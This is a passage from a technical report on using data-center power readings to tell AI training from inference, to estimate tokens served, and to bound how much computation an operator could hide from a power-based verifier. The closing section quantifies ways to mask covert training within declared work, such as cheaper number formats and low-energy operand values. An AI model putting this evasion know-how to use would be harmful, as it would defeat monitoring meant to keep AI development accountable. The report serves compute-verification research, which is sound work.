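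A definition based on purpose would come closest to what regulators care about, but power readings reveal almost nothing about purpose. Morrison and colleagues call the RL generator functionally identical to a large inference service. The same chips could solve the same math problems to help students or to train the next model, with the same power draw. A verifier would have to use the operator's records or network taps to find out where the answers went.

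Counting computation, including rollouts, seems the most sensible of the three choices, because it leaves small fine-tuning jobs alone and removes the advantage of moving rollout generation elsewhere. Power meters could then help check an operator's account of which chips generate rollouts, which train, and when, but the count would have to come from other evidence.

The table below gives the label a power-based test would probably assign to each workload. The labels are predictions, and so are the power patterns unless marked as measured.

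| Workload | Over seconds | Over a day | Probable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, phases taking turns | Long stretches of decode, then a short burst of training | No daily cycle, but repeated rounds lasting minutes or longer | Inference in most short records |
| RL, phases at once | Generators steady, trainers often waiting (average power measured for Olmo 3) | Nearly flat | Inference on most chips, training on the rest; probably inference for the whole site |
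| Bulk evaluation or synthetic data | High and fairly steady (measured on one server), perhaps with a cycle if servers run in step | Flat while the queue lasts | Inference on a fast meter unless there is a cycle; possibly training in hourly data |
| Live requests plus batch work | Like other inference | Flatter than user demand | Inference on a fast meter; unclear or training in hourly data |
| Long-running agents | Like other inference | Weaker cycle with a later peak | Inference on a fast meter; unclear in hourly data if tasks last most of a day |
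| Fine-tuning | Servers rise and fall together (measured on up to 16 servers), sometimes too slowly for the tracker | Flat for one long job; many short jobs follow working hours | Training near the chip; depends on size and speed at a facility meter |
| Asynchronous training | Many small cycles that partly cancel | Flat | Training near the chip; unclear or inference at a facility meter |
| Training across sites | Normal step cycle at each site, with occasional pauses | Flat | Training, but apparently a smaller run |

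## Can power readings show how much is being served?

A power meter can show how much a site serves only if the observer also knows how much energy each token takes. That figure can vary more than tenfold with the model, the chips and the way the operator runs them, so a meter alone gives a very rough estimate of the tokens served. Power readings are better at showing whether a known site is serving more or less than before.

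### From megawatts to tokens

To estimate a token count, an analyst starts with the energy at the meter, subtracts whatever did not go into serving, and divides the rest by the energy per token:

tokens = (*E* / PUE − *E*<sub>idle</sub> − *E*<sub>other</sub>) / *e*

*E* is the energy that enters the site over some period, and dividing it by the PUE removes cooling and other overhead. *E*<sub>idle</sub> is the energy servers use while they have no requests, *E*<sub>other</sub> is the energy used for training and other work, and *e* is the energy per token on the busy servers. Published values of *e* usually include the energy a busy server would use even without requests, so the analyst should not subtract that energy separately.

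Suppose a site draws 60 megawatts and has a PUE of 1.2. That leaves 50 megawatts for computing, or 1,200 megawatt-hours a day. If all of it goes into serving, and each watt-hour produces 1,000 to 10,000 output tokens, the site produces 1.2 to 12 trillion a day.

Idle servers hardly change this result. In the NLR measurements, an idle server draws about 15 percent as much power as a busy one, so if a fifth of the servers were idle, they would use less than 4 percent of the computing energy. Other work can change the result much more. If 20 of the 50 megawatts went to training, for example, the token count would fall by 40 percent.

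The rates in this example are illustrative, but recent measurements can replace them. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of 46 AI models on Nvidia H100 and B200 chips in 1,858 configurations. For language models, they kept each server full of requests and divided the energy its GPUs used by the number of tokens it produced. They did not measure the rest of the server, but they cite estimates that accelerators take 50 to 70 percent of a data center's power. At 60 percent, the GPUs at the example site would use 864 megawatt-hours a day.

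| Model and task, on B200s | GPU energy per output token (joules) | Output tokens per GPU watt-hour | Output tokens a day at the example site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, conversation | 0.151 | 24,000 | 21 trillion |
| Qwen 3 32B, science questions with reasoning | 0.312 | 11,500 | 10 trillion |
| Qwen 3 235B, science questions with reasoning | About 0.4 | 9,000 | 8 trillion |

These counts are near or above the top of the illustrative range. They are probably too high for a real site running the same models, because Chung and colleagues used settings that minimized energy and their servers never waited for requests. The first two rows are for the same model on the same chip, yet one count is twice the other.

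### What changes the energy per token

**Batch size** can have the largest effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that going from one request at a time to 64 cut the energy per output token on an H100 by a factor of 43 to 47. A request that runs alone bears the full cost of reading the model's weights, which a batch would share. If *B* is the batch size, a simple approximation is

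*e* = *a* / *B* + *c*

where *a* is the cost that the batch shares and *c* is the cost that each request adds. A 45-fold saving at a batch size of 64 implies that the shared cost makes up about 99 percent of the energy at a batch size of 1. The savings shrink as the batch grows, because *c* stays the same. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5, probably because their tests did not start from a single request.

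Larger batches also make each user wait longer for every token, so the operator must trade speed against efficiency. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs a public benchmark of inference systems, gives an example in *InferenceX Articles* in which raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. An idle H100 draws about a tenth of its maximum power. If the chips in the example are similar, each token would take about three times as much energy at the faster setting even if their power fell to the idle level. Some companies now sell fast modes like this at a premium, and a site serving many of these customers would produce far fewer tokens from the same power.

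**Model size** increases energy per token, but less than proportionally. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) reports that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 used 7.3 times as much energy per token as the 1-billion-weight version. In mixture-of-experts models, the number of weights used for each token matters as well as the total. Chung and colleagues found that the dense 32-billion-weight version of Qwen 3 needed 3.56 times as much energy as a 30-billion-weight version that uses only 3 billion weights per token. The 235-billion-weight version uses 22 billion per token, but it took more energy than the dense model because it needs more GPUs to hold its weights.

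**The length of prompts and answers** can push the energy per token in either direction. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) fits a straight line to measurements on an H200:

energy of a batch = *E*<sub>fixed</sub> + *N* × *E*<sub>step</sub>

*N* is the number of tokens in each answer. *E*<sub>fixed</sub> is the energy that doesn't depend on the answer's length, such as that used to read the prompt, and *E*<sub>step</sub> is the energy of one decode step for the whole batch. A longer answer spreads the fixed energy over more tokens, so it uses less fixed energy per token. But each step takes more energy as the context (the prompt and the answer so far) gets longer.

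The line fits answers of 10 to 512 tokens, but reasoning models often write thousands. In tests by Chung and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B averaged 627 tokens per answer in conversation and 7,035 on science questions, where each token took twice as much energy. The longer answers used so much memory that the server could handle only 128 at once instead of 512, and in conversation a cut of that size raised energy per token by a factor of about 1.4. The contexts were also longer on the science questions, which raised energy per token by a factor of 1.5 even when both tasks ran 128 requests at once. Energy per answer rose from 95 joules to 2,192, so it is even harder to infer the number of answers from a site's power than the number of tokens.

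Prompts can be far longer than answers. In SemiAnalysis's newest benchmark, the median input for coding-agent requests is 140,000 tokens, and at most 99.2 percent of the input could come from the cache in the median case. Before producing any output for such a request, the chips would have to process about 1,100 new tokens with a perfect cache, or all 140,000 with no cache.

**Number formats and hardware** have smaller effects. Chung and colleagues found that storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which should save energy, used more in all seven comparisons at batch sizes of 8 to 16, with a median increase of 30 percent. At batch sizes of 65 to 256, it used less in 11 of 12 comparisons, with a median saving of 11 percent. The newer B200 used less energy than the H100 in 88 percent of comparisons at the same response speed. The median saving was 35 percent, but results ranged from 82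 percent less to 53 percent more.

More memory can also save energy by allowing larger batches. One H100 could run OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B with at most 64 requests at a time. Two H100s could handle 2,048, and the energy per token fell by 68 percent.

Some of a site's output may not be text. The most demanding video model that Chung and colleagues tested used 1.16 million joules for one clip, enough for Qwen 3 32B to write about 7.7 million tokens of conversation. An analyst who does not know that a site generates video could therefore make a very inaccurate token estimate.

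### A check against DeepSeek's figures

DeepSeek reported how many servers it used and how many tokens it handled on one day in February 2025, which allows a rough check on the conversion, but it did not report power. Latif and colleagues recorded a maximum of 8.4 kilowatts on a similar server with eight H100s. If DeepSeek's 226.75 servers each averaged that much, together they would have drawn 1.9 megawatts and used about 46 megawatt-hours over the day. The 168 billion output tokens would then be about 3,700 per watt-hour. At 6 kilowatts per server, which may be closer to the truth for inference, the figure would be about 5,100. Both are well within the illustrative range of 1,000 to 10,000.

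Suppose an analyst knew only the energy used and had to guess the energy per token. Eight GPUs at 700 watts each would account for two-thirds of the assumed 8.4 kilowatts. Dividing the GPUs' share of the energy by the 0.4 joules per token measured for Qwen 3 235B would give an estimate of 274 billion output tokens, 1.6 times the actual number. Using the 0.151 joules for the smaller Qwen model would give 4.3 times the actual number. The first error is modest given that the rate came from a different model on newer chips, but the analyst would have to know which rate was the better guess.

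The answer also depends on what counts as a token. At 8.4 kilowatts per server, one watt-hour corresponds to 3,700 tokens if the count includes only output, 9,500 if it also includes the input tokens that the chips processed, and 17,000 if it adds the input tokens loaded from the cache. Two companies could therefore report token totals that differ more than fourfold for the same work.

Benchmark speeds suggest that DeepSeek's figures are plausible. In the LMSYS deployment, which ran DeepSeek's model on H100s, a prefill server processed 52,300 tokens a second and a decode server produced 22,300. At those speeds, DeepSeek's day of work would need about 146 servers, 59 for prefill and 87 for decode. DeepSeek used 227 on average. A live service needs spare capacity, and DeepSeek's was probably slower than a benchmark because its conversations were long. Atlas Cloud gives an average of 4,989 tokens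 in the cache for each output token. An analyst who relied on the benchmark speeds would have overestimated the day's output by about 55 percent.

### Changes at a known site

If the analyst has token counts from the site, most of these unknowns no longer matter. The analyst can then estimate the site's fixed power and the extra energy for each token from just two days with different loads, as long as nothing else changes. The simulated site in the study by Vercellino and colleagues illustrates this, with prompts in place of tokens. It drew 0.26 megawatts while serving 3,430 prompts a second in its least busy case, and 0.66 megawatts while serving 14,010 in its busiest. The line through those two points gives a fixed power of 130 kilowatts and 37.8 joules for each additional prompt. The table uses this line to estimate the two cases in between.

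| Average power (MW) | Prompts served per second | Estimate from power alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 3,430 | Used to fit the line |
| 0.39 | 6,950 | 6,870 |
| 0.53 | 10,490 | 10,570 |
| 0.66 | 14,010 | Used to fit the line |

Both estimates are within about 1 percent. But this is close to a best case, because the simulated site always runs the same model on the same chips and fills each busy server to a set limit. If the operator spread the requests evenly instead, the method could fail, because a server handling coding prompts already draws nearly full power at a quarter of its limit.

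An analyst can often estimate a relative change without token counts. Suppose a site's computing load rises from 50 to 60 megawatts. If none of the load is fixed, the amount served has risen by 20 percent. If 20 megawatts are fixed, it has risen by 33 percent. The analyst can therefore estimate an increase of 20 to 33 percent without knowing whether the site produces 2 trillion or 20 trillion tokens a day. Ordinary billing data would be enough for this estimate.

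The comparison becomes unreliable when the operator changes the model, the software or the chips. If a site replaced its H100s with B200s and achieved the median saving of 35 percent, it could serve 54 percent more tokens with the same power. Over a year or two, serving volume could therefore grow substantially while power use stayed flat. The analyst would need a new token count after each major change.

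### Which facts would help most

A trustworthy token count for one typical day would be the most useful single fact, because it would replace almost all the assumptions about the model and how the operator runs it. The count has to cover the same site as the meter. A company's published total usually covers many sites, so the analyst would need the energy use at all of them.

Without a count, it makes sense to first find out whatever could change the answer most. Suppose batch size could change it by a factor of 3, the type of request by a factor of 2 and the chips by a factor of 1.5. Together, they could change it by a factor of 9. Identifying the chips would reduce that to a factor of 6, while learning the batch size would reduce it to a factor of 3.

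Outsiders rarely know the batch size, but a paying customer can measure how quickly a service produces tokens. A very fast service probably uses small batches. An analyst who knows the model can also look for benchmarks of it or a similar one. With the number of chips, the analyst could calculate the average power draw per chip, and so tell whether many are idle.

At a mixed site, the estimate can also depend heavily on the split between serving and other work, which the analyst may have to get from the operator. The PUE matters much less, since using 1.1 instead of 1.2 would raise the estimate by only 9 percent.

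### How much computation could an operator hide?

An operator may also want to mislead the observer. To detect this, the observer has to predict how much power the declared work should draw, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* examines how much undeclared work the uncertainty in that prediction could hide. The study counts arithmetic operations, not tokens, and assumes that the meter has not been tampered with and that the declared work ran.

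At any moment, a chip's power is

*P* = *r* × *F* + *P*<sub>0</sub>

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation, and *P*<sub>0</sub> is the overhead that the chip draws regardless of its work. The meter records only *P*. Many operations at a low *r* can draw the same power as a few at a high *r*, so the power record cannot show how many operations the chip performed.

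The operator can change *r* in several ways. In tests on an Nvidia A100, the number format changed it by a factor of 13.5. The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of 1.88, because transistors use energy when they switch, and multiplying zeros switches fewer of them. Moving data from more distant memory added only 4 percent in these tests. The researchers could not control the chip's voltage, but estimate that it could change *r* by another factor of 1.5. Across the operations they measured, *r* ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so one joule could power anywhere from about 50 billion operations to more than a trillion.

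**The energy bound.** Suppose the operator declares *C*<sub>dec</sub> operations over a period of length *T*. The verifier can calculate the most energy that an honest run could use, with every declared operation at its highest cost, *r*<sub>hi</sub>, and the overhead at its highest level. A reading below that total raises no alarm. An operator who wants to cheat does the declared work at its lowest cost, *r*<sub>lo</sub>, keeps the overhead as low as possible, and spends the difference on hidden work. If each hidden operation costs at least *r*<sub>cov</sub>, the number of hidden operations is at most

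*C*<sub>cov</sub> = [(*r*<sub>hi</sub> − *r*<sub>lo</sub>) × *C*<sub>dec</sub> + Δ*P*<sub>0</sub> × *T*] / *r*<sub>cov</sub>

where Δ*P*<sub>0</sub> is the gap between the highest and lowest overhead power. Let *F*<sub>max</sub> be the chip's peak rate in the declared number format. The most it could do in that format is then *F*<sub>max</sub> × *T* operations, and *h* is the share of this capacity that the declared work uses. Dividing by the capacity gives the hidden work as a fraction of it:

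energy bound = *h* × (*r*<sub>hi</sub> − *r*<sub>lo</sub>) / *r*<sub>cov</sub> + Δ*P*<sub>0</sub> / (*r*<sub>cov</sub> × *F*<sub>max</sub>)

**The capacity limit.** The hidden work also has to fit on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share *h* of the time, which leaves at most 1 − *h*. If the chip runs the hidden format *γ* times as fast as the declared one, then

capacity limit = (1 − *h*) × *γ*

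The hidden work can't exceed either limit. With more declared work, more hidden work can go unnoticed in the energy record, but less chip time is left for it.

| Symbol | Value for the A100 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *r*<sub>hi</sub> and *r*<sub>lo</sub> | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules | Measured for 16-bit operations, assuming the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used this format |
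| *r*<sub>cov</sub> | 0.51 picojoules | Measured by adding 8-bit multiplications of zeros to a fixed workload |
| Δ*P*<sub>0</sub> | 41.2 watts | Measured from a cold chip to one that had just finished heavy work, plus a 5 percent meter tolerance |
| *F*<sub>max</sub> | 312 trillion operations a second | Published 16-bit peak |
| *γ* | 2 | Published 8-bit peak divided by the 16-bit peak |

With these values, the energy bound is 2.14 × *h* + 0.26 and the capacity limit is 2 × (1 − *h*). They meet at 1.16, when the declared work uses 42 percent of capacity. In this worst case, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the most the chip could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work could use 8-bit operations, which run twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. If the hidden work also had to use 16-bit numbers, which the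 researchers consider much more likely for secretly training a frontier model, the worst case would be 66 percent.

These are upper limits that real schedules may never reach. To find out how much work an operator could hide, the researchers compared pairs of ten-second runs on an A100. One run did the declared work with values that take a lot of energy to process. The other did the same number of declared operations with values that take little energy, and added hidden 8-bit work until the energy use matched. In the most successful case, the declared work used 21.6 percent of capacity and the hidden work equaled another 41 percent, almost twice as much, without raising an alarm. The true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. The test shows how much work can go undetected, but it doesn't show that anyone could train a useful model this way, because the hidden operations used about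 as little energy as multiplying zeros.

The verifier can lower the limit with more information or stronger assumptions. Each row of the table adds to the ones above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again on trusted hardware | 0.34 |
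| Hidden work costs at least as much as a real language-model layer | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and had its data loaded throughout | 0.059 |

Running the declared work again helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed and how it moved data through memory. Clock speed matters because it is tied to voltage, which changes the energy per operation. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1, and the researchers say nobody can yet deploy a reliable way to observe clock speed. The limit of 0.34 also assumes the verifier's chips match the operator's to within 0.05 picojoules per operation. Four A100s matched each other about that closely, but with a gap of 0.2 picojoules, which might arise between different kinds of chip, the limit would be about 0.54.

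The fall to 0.071 comes from an assumption about the cheater. The researchers measured an 8-bit version of one layer of a small language model, running on real text, and found that each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, five times as much as multiplying zeros. They do not claim that all useful work uses that much. The last step excludes the low overhead of a cold chip, because a chip that works throughout the period cannot be cold. Most of the remaining 0.059 comes from uncertainty about overhead, and a trusted on-site reading of the overhead would halve the figure to 0.030.

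All the measurements come from A100s and from the chips' own energy counters. A meter outside the server would also record cooling and power-conversion losses, which would widen the range of possible overhead. The declared work was large matrix multiplications, and the location of their data hardly affected how much energy they used. The researchers expect location to matter much more for memory-heavy work. Decode is that kind of work, so a site that declares inference might be able to hide more than these figures suggest.

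The study gives no limit for a whole facility, because an operator could choose how to spread the declared work over its chips. If the lowest figure, 0.059, held for a site with 100,000 chips, the hidden work could equal the full output of 5,900 of them. Scher and colleagues estimate in their draft agreement that 1,600 H100s could complete a prohibited training run in about a week.
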